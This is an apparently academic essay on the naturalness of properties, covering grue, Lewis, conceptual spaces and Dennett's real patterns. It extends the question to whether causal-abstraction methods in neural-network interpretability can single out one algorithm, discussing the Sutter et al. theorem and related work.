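Another question is why $L$ should be English and not Mandarin. Williams thinks the answer depends on whether reference explains anything. A list of the chemical elements with their valences would be a poor theory of valence, because valence is supposed to explain other facts. If reference is also explanatory, a theory that relies on a list of English words is just as poor. But perhaps only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain what people do, and the reference of single words is a convenient way to calculate those conditions. In that case, an arbitrary choice of $L$ may do no harm.

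Lewis held a view close to this in 1975, before he adopted natural properties. He wrote that the meanings of words "depend on our ways of evaluating grammars" and are no more objective than our notion of the best grammar. Williams points out that this view explains why our standards for judging theories are a good way to find out what a word means, since the word means whatever the best theory by those standards assigns to it. On Williams's reading, Lewis kept this idea and later brought in natural properties to make the standard of simplicity objective.

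### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Simplicity causes the same problem in Lewis's theory of laws. He held that the laws of nature are the generalisations in whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with information. But a purpose-made predicate can shrink any theory to a single short sentence. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* gives a numerical version, in which a quantity Ξ is defined to be zero exactly when all of a theory's hypotheses hold, so the whole theory becomes Ξ = 0. Measuring simplicity by counting the kinds of thing a theory postulates doesn't avoid the problem, since we can always introduce one kind that includes all the others.

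Lewis's remedy was to compare theories only in the language of perfectly natural properties. In 2009, the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed instead that laws are relative to each science's own basic kinds. A science's laws are the generalisations in the best summary that uses those kinds. A regularity about predators and prey can then be a law relative to the vocabulary of ecology, however long it would be if stated in terms of quarks. This fits the way scientists in different fields work, but it gives them no way to choose a vocabulary, and someone who starts from grue and bleen will get a best summary too.

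If laws are relative, counterfactuals and causation may be too. In Lewis's philosophy, what would have happened if someone had struck a match depends partly on the laws, and causation depends on what would have happened. Meacham and Eddon (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, compare several versions of the theory of laws that avoid perfectly natural properties. They then propose a systematic way to remove these properties from Lewis's accounts of duplication, intrinsic properties, causation, counterfactuals and reference. Lewis had argued for natural properties largely on the grounds that they are useful in many areas of philosophy. If Meacham and Eddon are right that other means can serve the same purposes, his argument is much weaker, although natural properties might still exist.

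### Convex regions of a conceptual space

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors holds that naturalness depends on how a mind organises similarities. He represents a person's knowledge of a subject as a conceptual space, in which each dimension stands for a quality and each point for a possible object, with similar objects close together. The standard example is colour, with dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. Scholz explains that researchers construct such a space by asking people how similar pairs of colour patches look, then placing the patches so that the distances between them match the answers as closely as possible.

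A concept is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors's rule is that a property is natural only if its region is convex. A region $C$ is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points:

$$\text{if } x, y \in C \text{ and } 0 \le a \le 1, \text{ then } a x + (1-a)\,y \in C$$

We can describe each emerald by its hue and the date when someone first examines it. Let hue run from 0 to 2, with greens below 1 and blues from 1 upwards, and count years from Goodman's date $t$. Green covers every point with a hue below 1, which is a convex strip. A green stone of hue 0.2 first examined one year before $t$ and a blue stone of hue 1.2 first examined three years after $t$ are both grue. A stone halfway between them has a hue of 0.7 and is first examined one year after $t$. It is green but nobody examined it before $t$, so it isn't grue. The region for grue therefore fails the convexity test.

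But we could have used a different dimension. Let $g$ equal the hue for stones examined before $t$. For later stones, let $g$ be the hue plus 1 if the stone is green and the hue minus 1 if it is blue. The two grue stones now both have a $g$ of 0.2, and so does every point between them. Grue covers every point with $g$ below 1, so grue is now convex and green is not.

Täljedal's *Conceptual Space and Projectibility* quotes Gärdenfors's 1990 remark that "it is not difficult to construct" a space in which grue is convex. Täljedal draws a colour circle made entirely of such predicates, in which grue lies between bleen and "yellet" (yellow before the date and violet afterwards). Every colour in it is convex and keeps the same neighbours before and after the date. Gärdenfors replies that only spaces built on natural quality dimensions count. Täljedal objects that the choice of dimensions, not convexity,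 then excludes grue.

The objection is correct, but Gärdenfors can answer that people don't choose their dimensions freely, because their similarity judgments determine them. This settles which concepts are natural for humans but leaves the question open for a creature that judges similarity differently. The same choice of dimensions arises for neural networks. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder is active for all activations on one side of a flat boundary. This region is always convex, whether the latent tracks French or French football, so we can't use convexity in activation space to decide which is the better feature.

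Scorzato tries to restrict the choice to quantities we can measure directly. He postulates that a single direct measurement always gives a central value with a convex range of error around it. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Suppose we examine a stone of hue 0.2 at a time so close to $t$ that our clock can't tell whether it is before or after $t$. Its hue is still about 0.2, but its $g$ is either about 0.2 or about 1.2, so we don't measure $g$ directly. This is a reasonable restriction on scientific vocabularies, and it would exclude Ξ in most cases, but only if no instrument detects $g$ itself. Someone with such an instrument would get a single range for $g$ and two separate ranges for hue.

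Convexity has problems even in ordinary spaces. Scholz notes that "not black" covers a convex region but doesn't seem at all natural, so convexity can't be sufficient for naturalness. Täljedal doubts that it is necessary. "Mortal" applies to things that are alive and later dead, and its region bends in the same way as grue's, yet we confidently generalise that all human beings are mortal. One could reply that dispositions belong in a different kind of space, but then naturalness again depends on the choice of space. Thomas Mormann argues that convexity is ill-defined and unstable in many colour spaces. On a circle, for instance, opposite hues are connected by two equally short routes, so it is unclear which colours lie between them. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argues that the requirement causes problems within Gärdenfors's own theory.

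In later work Gärdenfors relies less on convexity alone. Douven and Gärdenfors (2018), in *What are natural concepts?*, propose that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. According to Scholz, the design has to balance making concepts carry a lot of information about the world with keeping them few enough for a limited mind to handle. On this account, convex regions result from good design.

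### Real patterns

Patterns in data show more clearly what depends on the interpreter and what does not. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses them to ask whether beliefs are real. He prints six frames of 900 dots each. The same program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with varying amounts of random noise. One way to send a frame is to list every dot, which takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description. In the noisiest frame, the exceptions take up all the space that the rule saves. He is reluctant to say that the pattern is still there, even though he knows which program produced the frame.

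Dennett argues that naming the noisy frame "F" and sending only the name doesn't shorten its description, because the name has to belong to a system that could name every possible frame, and the longest names in such a system take 900 bits. The same objection applies to the quantity Ξ, because whoever sends "Ξ = 0" must also send the definition of Ξ. The choice of code still matters somewhat. If two general-purpose programming languages can each express a translator for the other, the shortest descriptions of the same data in them differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible for a large body of data but can change the conclusion for a small one.

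A smaller example, adapted from Dennett, shows how two observers can rightly prefer different patterns. A 256-bit string mostly repeats eight 1s followed by eight 0s, but 16 of its bits are flipped. Jones uses the simple repeating rule. Brown notices that 12 of the 16 flipped bits are at positions 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 240, and adds this to the rule. Suppose Jones's rule takes 20 bits to state and Brown's takes 50. Each flipped bit that a rule doesn't cover takes another 8 bits to locate, since there are 256 positions.

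| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to state the rule | 20 | 50 |
| Exceptions left over | 16 | 4 |
| Bits to describe the string exactly | 20 + 16 × 8 = 148 | 50 + 4 × 8 = 82 |

Both exact descriptions are shorter than 256 bits, so both patterns are real, whatever Jones or Brown want. They also can't find a real pattern wherever they like. For example, a rule that 1s and 0s alternate one by one gets about half the string wrong, and listing its exceptions takes more bits than the string itself.

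Which pattern is better to use depends on the observer. If an exact copy is required, Brown's is better. If Jones is willing to accept some mistakes, he can leave out the list of exceptions. Let $c$ be the number of extra bits of description an observer would accept to avoid one mistake. Counting each mistake as $c$ bits, the total is $20 + 16c$ for Jones's rule and $50 + 4c$ for Brown's. Jones's rule is therefore better when $c$ is below 2.5, and Brown's is better when $c$ is above 2.5. An observer who can store only 40 bits has to use Jones's rule whatever the value of $c$.

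In an example of Dennett's, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really a pattern. Jones replies that his own pattern is easier to calculate and is making him just as rich, and that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

When choosing a description, computation can matter far more than storage. Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, in which one simple rule determines a cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. They could also ask what a good chess player would do, which takes a moment but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The chess description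 is worth having despite these errors because it saves so much work.

Economy of description still doesn't separate green from grue. A list of a thousand emeralds examined before $t$ shrinks to "all green" or "all grue", and the two summaries differ only about emeralds that aren't on the list. James McAllister reads Dennett as having two criteria for real patterns, economy of description and projectability, and this example shows why the second is needed. Dennett also treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual case for real patterns.

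Futrell and Mahowald (2026) still use the idea in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, where they say the structures that linguists have identified are real patterns of language. They think these patterns help explain the behaviour of both brains and language models, but they don't claim that a model's internal representations must match any particular theory of syntax.

### Goals, limits and conventions

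In the string example, naturalness depends on the interpreter's goals and limits. How much a mistake matters depends on the goals. A copy editor wants to remove the misprints from a sentence, but Dennett, who includes a badly misspelt sentence to make a point, wants the printer to leave some in. Interpreters with the same goals can still differ because of their storage, computing power or senses. Dennett points out that the stripes in a frame are obvious to the eye but disappear if we write the same bits as a string of base-16 digits.

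A useful test for a convention is whether everyone could have chosen otherwise and done equally well. Jones and Brown could write black as 1 and white as 0, or the other way round, and their predictions would be just as good as long as everyone did the same. Dependence on goals or limits fails this test. For example, if Jones can't store Brown's rule, agreeing to use it won't help him.

Once the goals and limits are fixed, one pattern can be objectively better than another. Suppose both observers have plenty of storage and each mistake adds 1 bit to a rule's total. Jones's rule then totals 36 bits and Brown's 54, so it would be an error for either observer to prefer Brown's. If each mistake adds 4 bits, the totals are 84 and 66, and the error is to prefer Jones's. Douven and Gärdenfors's account has the same structure, since a design can be optimal only for given demands. When two options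 are exactly equal, as these rules are at 2.5 bits per mistake, the goals and limits don't determine the choice, and a convention can settle it.

The accounts in this section combine these kinds of dependence to different degrees. The vocabulary of a science depends largely on what its practitioners want to explain. Human colour concepts depend on the limits of eyes and memory, and to some extent on convention about where to put the boundaries. Parochial eligibility depends mostly on convention, because English could have had different words. Entrenchment is harder to classify, because a community's words may begin as a convention, but a long record of successful predictions with them gives the community a reason to keep them.

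### Two communities and a larger memory

In the earlier example, French speakers use "vert" for slightly bluer shades than "green" covers. Each community can make good predictions in its own words and can learn the other's. Goodman's account fits this case well because both words are entrenched where people use them, and Gärdenfors's does because both words cover convex regions. Only the parochial account fits it poorly, because it interprets one community using the other's words.

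A community could have used "grue" and "bleen" for as long as we have used "green" and "blue". Until $t$ its predictions about emeralds would be as successful as ours, and by Goodman's standard its members would be right to predict that the next emerald will be grue, just as we are right to predict green. When somebody opened a new mine after $t$, one community would be wrong. The difference between them can't be a convention, since they wouldn't do equally well. It doesn't come from their goals, because both want to predict the colours of emeralds.

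Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, explain why we should expect the grue speakers to be wrong. They describe two ideal conditions for learning from a sample. The sample must be random, and each object's properties must not depend on which objects are sampled. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, 700 green and 300 blue, and we examine a random 100 before $t$. About 70 will be green, and therefore grue. Of the 900 not examined before $t$, about 630 are green and 270 blue. Someone who projects green correctly expects about 70% of these to be green. Someone who projects grue expects about 70% to be grue, but only the blue 30% are.

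This argument requires the colours to stay the same when we choose a different sample, but it doesn't require a list of natural properties, and Thorn and Schurz allow people to project very contrived properties. A grue speaker could claim that stones stay grue instead of keeping their colour, so that an examined green stone would have been blue if nobody had examined it before $t$. That is a strange claim about how examining affects stones, and switching languages can't make it true. The requirement also relies on distinguishing properties a thing has in itself from properties that depend on its relations to other things. Lewis would say that we need natural properties to draw this distinction, so his followers may think the argument still depends on naturalness.

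Even perceiving grue directly wouldn't settle whether one should project it. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, whose sensor detects only whether a thing is grue. She doesn't know the date, and every emerald in her sample is grue. She then learns that it is now $t$ and works out that her emeralds must all be green. Thorn and Schurz argue that she should expect other emeralds to be green too, although her sensor never registered green. They reject a rival solution to Goodman's puzzle partly because it gives the wrong answer in Tamara's case, and partly because it implies that creatures who perceive the world in terms of grue and bleen could be right to project grue.

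The other kind of test uses a being with a far larger memory than ours. It could easily store Brown's rule, or even the whole string. With enough computing power, it could predict the chess computer cell by cell without thinking about chess. On Dennett's account, the chess pattern would still be real because a shorter description would still exist, but the being would have less reason to use it. On Douven and Gärdenfors's account, the being might have different natural concepts from ours, because a mind that can handle thousands of colour concepts has less need to limit how many it uses. Goodman's account gives no special weight to memory, so the being's natural predicates would be whichever it had used successfully.

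More memory would not help the being choose between green and grue, because the two hypotheses would fit equally well even if it remembered every emerald that anyone has ever examined. Cognitive limits help to explain why we have a few broad colour concepts instead of thousands of narrow ones, but not why green is a better guide to the future than grue.

### Why predictions succeed

Realists about naturalness think interpreter-dependent accounts fail to explain why our predictions about emeralds, and most other things, keep coming true. This success would be no surprise if our concepts matched real divisions in the world, but it would seem to be a miracle if they merely suited our history or our minds.

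In a 2024 paper included in his dissertation, Scholz raises this objection against Gärdenfors. He reconstructs Gärdenfors's argument in three steps: our most projectible concepts are convex, convex concepts have been the most successful in reasoning, and they have succeeded because they are natural. But if "natural" only means that a concept fits the way we think, the third step doesn't explain why reasoning with such concepts succeeds. The argument then shows only that we keep the concepts that have worked, which is Goodman's view.

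The usual reply, from Quine, is that creatures whose predictions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors' sense of similarity should fit their surroundings. Scholz answers that bad reasoning can also help an animal survive. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about predators, but running may help it live longer. The appeal to evolution is even weaker for grue. Before $t$, creatures disposed to project grue would have done exactly as well as our ancestors, so natural selection couldn't have removed them.

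By the time he finished the dissertation, Scholz had moved away from strong realism. The argument from success infers that realism is the best explanation, and he no longer thinks there is an agreed standard for what makes an explanation best. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer also influenced him. Scientists could not establish the boiling point of water independently, because they could check each measurement only against other measurements and theories. They identified sources of interference, such as impurities in the water, until their results agreed closely. They gained reliable knowledge this way without first proving that their concept of temperature matched a division in nature.

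Scholz now separates two problems that Gärdenfors's account treats as one. The first is why we reason with so few of the possible concepts, and he thinks the geometry of similarity is a real advance on this problem. The second is what makes some of those concepts objective, and he looks to systematic scientific testing for the answer. Convexity can't make a concept objective, since a fictional kind such as orcs may also have a convex region.

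Thorn and Schurz instead explain the success of predictions by how samples relate to populations. When samples are random and things keep their properties whether or not we examine them, most samples resemble the whole population, so predictions from them usually succeed. They find that a certain kind of natural property makes predictions more reliable mainly when the sample is small. Naturalness is therefore useful to a limited extent, and it helps an interpreter who can examine ten emeralds more than one who can examine ten thousand.

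These replies concede part of the objection. Something that no interpreter chose, such as emeralds keeping their colour when nobody examines them, has to explain why predictions come true. But the realist also needs to show that one ranking of properties is best for every interpreter, and successful predictions don't show this. Jones and Brown both predict the same string much better than chance, and regularities in that string explain both successes.

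## Why an unrestricted search can find any algorithm in a network

Researchers can test a proposed account of a network's algorithm by changing activations partway through a computation and checking whether the answer changes as the account implies. An incorrect account might match the network's ordinary answers, but we would expect it to fail this stricter test. Yet almost any algorithm for the task can pass if researchers may translate activations into its variables however they like.

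### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. If we give one of the algorithm's variables a new value and make the corresponding change in the network, both should produce the same answer.

To make the corresponding change, we need to know which part of the network goes with which variable. Early versions of the method gave each variable its own neurons. Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers now usually first apply an alignment map $\phi$, which turns the activation at one layer into a new list of equally many numbers. Some of these numbers stand for a variable of the algorithm, and the rest aren't assigned to any variable. The map has to be reversible so that researchers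 can change a number in the list and convert the result back into an activation.

The standard test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and record both activations at the chosen layer.
2. Apply $\phi$ to both activations.
3. In the base's list, replace the numbers that stand for a variable $V$ with the source's numbers.
4. Translate the list back into an activation and let the later layers finish the computation.
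5. Run the algorithm on the base, but give $V$ the value it has on the source. Compare the two answers.

The activation that enters the later layers in step 4 is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})_V,\ \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

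Researchers often find the map $\phi$ with distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and others. They choose how many numbers represent each variable, then keep the network's weights fixed and train $\phi$ on many swaps so that the network's answers match the algorithm's. If $\phi$ leaves activations as they are, each variable must correspond to particular neurons. A linear map, in practice a rotation or reflection, lets variables lie along any directions, as expected under the linear representation hypothesis. A non-linear map can also match variables to curved or scattered sets of activations.

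### One network and two algorithms

Two algorithms can fit the same small network but imply different things about what it has computed partway through. One example is a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network copies its inputs $a$ and $b$ into a hidden layer, so $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$, which add up to $|h_1 - h_2|$. The network outputs 1 if this sum is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

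Here are two accounts of what the hidden layer contains:

- The late algorithm has two variables, $P = a$ and $Q = b$, and its answer is $P$ XOR $Q$. The comparison happens after the hidden layer.
- The early algorithm has one variable, $Z = a$ XOR $b$, and its answer is a copy of $Z$. The comparison has already happened.

For the late algorithm, $\phi$ can leave every activation unchanged. For the early algorithm, let $\phi$ exchange the points (0, 1) and (1, 1) and leave all other points alone. The first new number, $z$, then stands for $Z$, and the second, $r$, is left over:

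| Input $(a, b)$ | Activation $(h_1, h_2)$ | Relabelled $(z, r)$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

On a normal run with input (1, 1), the late algorithm has $P = 1$ and $Q = 1$, so its answer is 0. The early algorithm has $Z = 0$, so its answer is also 0, as is the network's.

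With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping $Z$ changes the early algorithm's answer to 1. In the network, the base's list is (0, 1), and replacing its first number with the source's gives (1, 1). This translates back to the activation (0, 1), and the network answers 1, matching the algorithm. With the same base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping $P$ gives the late algorithm $P = 0$ and $Q = 1$, so its answer is 1. The network's activation becomes (0, 1), and it again answers 1. The other swaps also match, so both algorithms have an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

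### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom is general. If nothing limits the alignment map, then for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map makes the two match perfectly. The theorem covers swaps whose values some input could have produced, including swaps that build on earlier ones. It has five assumptions:

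- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
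- The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The XOR network can also show how the proof works. Consider a third algorithm, with the variable $U = a$ OR $b$. Its answer is 1 if $U = 1$ and the inputs are not both 1. Let the first new number, $u$, stand for $U$, and let the leftover number record the whole input as $r = 2a + b$. The four inputs then have the lists (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Swapping $U$ can also produce four other lists, which no input produces. We can assign each of them an unused activation that gives the answer we want:

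| List after a swap $(u, r)$ | Algorithm's answer | Activation we assign | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | (4, 4) | 0 |

We can pair off the remaining points of the plane to make the map reversible. The algorithm now matches the network on every input and every swap, even though the network never computes OR. The map works as a lookup table in which we have stored the algorithm's answers.

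The proof does this layer by layer for networks and algorithms of any size. Different inputs have different activations, so the leftover numbers can always record what the algorithm needs. Unused activations never run out because inputs are countable and activations are not. This last step assumes that activations are exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 before training, again ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

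### What trained maps achieved

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on two tasks. They used reversible neural networks for the non-linear maps.

In the first task, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. The researchers tested three algorithms. One checks each pair separately and then compares the results, another has a variable only for whether the items in the first pair match, and a third copies the first item before working out the answer.

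With linear maps, accuracy for the first two algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. Non-linear maps also worked on untrained networks. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy with the algorithm that checks both pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

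In the second task, indirect object identification, a text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a variable for whether the text named the giver first or second. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

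In the largest model, simpler maps worked better as training proceeded. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to perform the task well at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that training made the variable easier to find. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even they had learned part of the task.

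Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, interpret these experiments differently. They say that the researchers found suitable maps strikingly hard to identify, and that the maps "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. Their account fits the results for one of the three equality algorithms, whose accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, but not the nearly perfect scores on the other two or the 100% accuracy on language models.

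Even there, the problem seems to be the map's limited capacity. With 1,280,000 training examples, the non-linear map's accuracy didn't exceed 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. With only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on them exceeded 99%, presumably because it memorised them. The network had kept information about the first item, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation. But it had moved inputs with matching equality relations very close together, which would make them hard for a map to tell apart.

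The evidence better supports a narrower version of Geiger and colleagues' claim. On the name task, the maps did well on new texts with familiar names but had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training. Learning a map that carried over to new kinds of cases was harder than learning one that worked on familiar cases, which was often easy.

The theorem also doesn't cover the results for untrained models, because it assumes that the network already performs the task. If the base and the source are the same text, a swap changes nothing, whatever the map, so an untrained model's wrong answers stay wrong. The algorithm therefore isn't a causal abstraction of the untrained model in the strict sense, despite the perfect score on swaps. Researchers can catch this problem by also checking ordinary runs, but that check won't rule out the wrong algorithms for a network that does perform the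 task.

### Many explanations from simple maps

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations even with much simpler maps, so overly powerful maps don't fully account for the problem. They asked whether a fixed behaviour of a network has a unique mechanistic explanation under the tests researchers normally use. They trained networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all candidate explanations.

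Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways. One was to look for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and then to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A gate counted as a valid interpretation if ranges of the neuron's activation corresponded consistently to 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 interpretations instead, without explaining the difference.)

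The other way was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that could carry its variables. The researchers tried two:

- ($a$ OR $b$) AND NOT ($a$ AND $b$)
- ($a$ AND NOT $b$) OR ($b$ AND NOT $a$)

Both algorithms fitted the network with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The search found 159 such fits in total, even though it considered only sets of neurons and simple ways of reading 0 or 1 from them.

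The researchers repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. Among networks where they found at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose with network size, from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

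These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But a network may compute the same thing twice, in which case both locations are correct. And a circuit that works with the rest of the network removed may not be the one the whole network relies on. The researchers suggest a stricter test that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

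This doesn't remove the problem, because two different XOR algorithms passed the usual causal test in the same network. A better test might single out one of them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone would be enough to choose between explanations, and ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron. They also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several could be equally good for prediction and control.

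### Putnam's and Searle's arguments

Philosophers had already worried that it is too easy to find computations in things. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another by fixed rules. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock goes through four physical states, $s_1$ to $s_4$. If we let "A" mean "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and "B" mean "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B as well. In 1992 John Searle suggested that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the workings of a word processor.

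Putnam's argument about reference uses similar freedom, since new pairings of words and things can keep every sentence true. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger argument of this kind about computation. The premises compare as follows:

| Question | Putnam and Searle | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does implementation require? | A translation from physical states to computational states | A translation from activations to an algorithm's variables |
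| Which translations count? | Any | Any reversible one |
| Why are there enough states? | The object is never in exactly the same state twice, or has a vast number of parts | Different inputs produce different activations, and unused activations remain |
| What has to match? | The sequence of states that actually occurs | The answer on every input and after every permitted swap |
| What is a computational state like? | A single undivided state | Several variables that we can change separately |
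| Which systems are covered? | Ordinary physical objects | Networks that already perform the task |

The parallel holds for the first three premises. In both cases, a match is inevitable because there are many states and no limit on how we group them.

The last three premises differ. The theorem covers only different ways of computing what the network already computes, so it doesn't apply to rocks and walls or show that an XOR network implements a chess program. It also requires the match to survive interventions. Critics of Putnam thought such a requirement would block his argument, because a rock that happens to go through states A, B, A, B might not have done so if something had disturbed it. Chalmers proposed that an implementation must also divide the system into suitable parts, each with the right causal relations to the others. The theorem shows that requiring separate variables and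 correct responses to swaps isn't enough.

Each of the new numbers may depend on every neuron in a layer, so Chalmers could reply that they aren't really parts of the network. But a direction in activation space may also depend on every neuron in a layer, and a rule that excluded every such mixture would exclude the linear features researchers most often look for. Chalmers would therefore need some way to tell good mixtures from bad ones.

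### Replies

One suggestion, which Geiger and colleagues trace to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is to allow only natural translations. The lookup table for OR certainly looks unnatural. For the early algorithm, though, it is harder to say why the relabelling is worse than the original description. When all the numbers are 0 or 1, the two descriptions are related by

$$z = h_1 \text{ XOR } h_2,\quad r = h_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_1 = z \text{ XOR } r,\quad h_2 = r$$

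Each description's numbers can be defined in terms of the other's, and the definitions have the same form in both directions, as they did for green and grue. In the original description, the first layer copies the inputs and the later layers compare them, while in the new one the first layer compares them and the later layers copy the result. Both descriptions pass the intervention tests, so we need some other reason to start from one description's numbers.

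A related idea is to accept a complex map only if it fits much better than a simple one. Lewis made a similar trade-off between naturalness and fit but never said how much weight each should have. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh complexity against fit for alignment maps either. They point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes, classifiers that read a property off activations. A powerful probe can learn the property for itself instead of revealing what the network encodes.

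Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem, but it also rules out the OR algorithm in the XOR network. Any linear map splits the activation (1, 1) into a part for $U$ and a leftover part. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is 0 for the whole activation, so if it is $x$ for the $U$ part, it is $-x$ for the leftover part. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, a swap leaves only the $U$ part, where the difference is $x$. Reversing the base and source leaves only the leftover part, where the difference is $-x$. The network's output doesn't depend on the sign, so it is the same both times, but the algorithm requires 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

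Restricting the search to linear maps excludes some contrived algorithms, but the early and late algorithms both remain. The late one needs no relabelling. The early one works with the linear map $d = h_1 - h_2$ and $s = h_1 + h_2$, where $Z$ is 1 whenever $d$ is 1 or −1. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in the source's $d$ gives $d = 1$ and $s = 2$. This corresponds to the activation (1.5, 0.5), for which the network outputs 1, as the early algorithm requires.

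Linear maps can also miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using direction to encode each symbol's identity and magnitude to encode its position. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Restricting the search to linear maps is therefore safe only if there is independent reason to think that the network encodes the variables linearly.

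Other philosophers want an independent account of what a network's internal states represent. On this view, a state can play the role of $Z$ only if it represents that the inputs differ. Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for representing a property: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent it. The relabelled number $z$ meets the first two, since it always indicates whether the inputs differ and changing it changes the answer.

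The third condition causes more trouble. Suppose a network computes XOR correctly except on one input. We might say that it misrepresents that input, but an algorithm that includes the same error would fit the network better. To call the answer a mistake, we have to prefer XOR because it is simpler, even though it fits less well. An account of content helps only if it justifies that preference, for example by appealing to how the network learned. If content depends only on a state's causal role, every alignment map that passes the test will yield its own contents.

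Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm. They define implementation as causal abstraction after a permitted translation, and they are willing to permit any translation because each one gives a way to control the network and to answer questions about what would happen if a variable were different. They suggest reading the theorem as a recipe for building such controls. Similar theorems in other fields show that any successful agent must contain some internal model of its surroundings, and people usually welcome those results.

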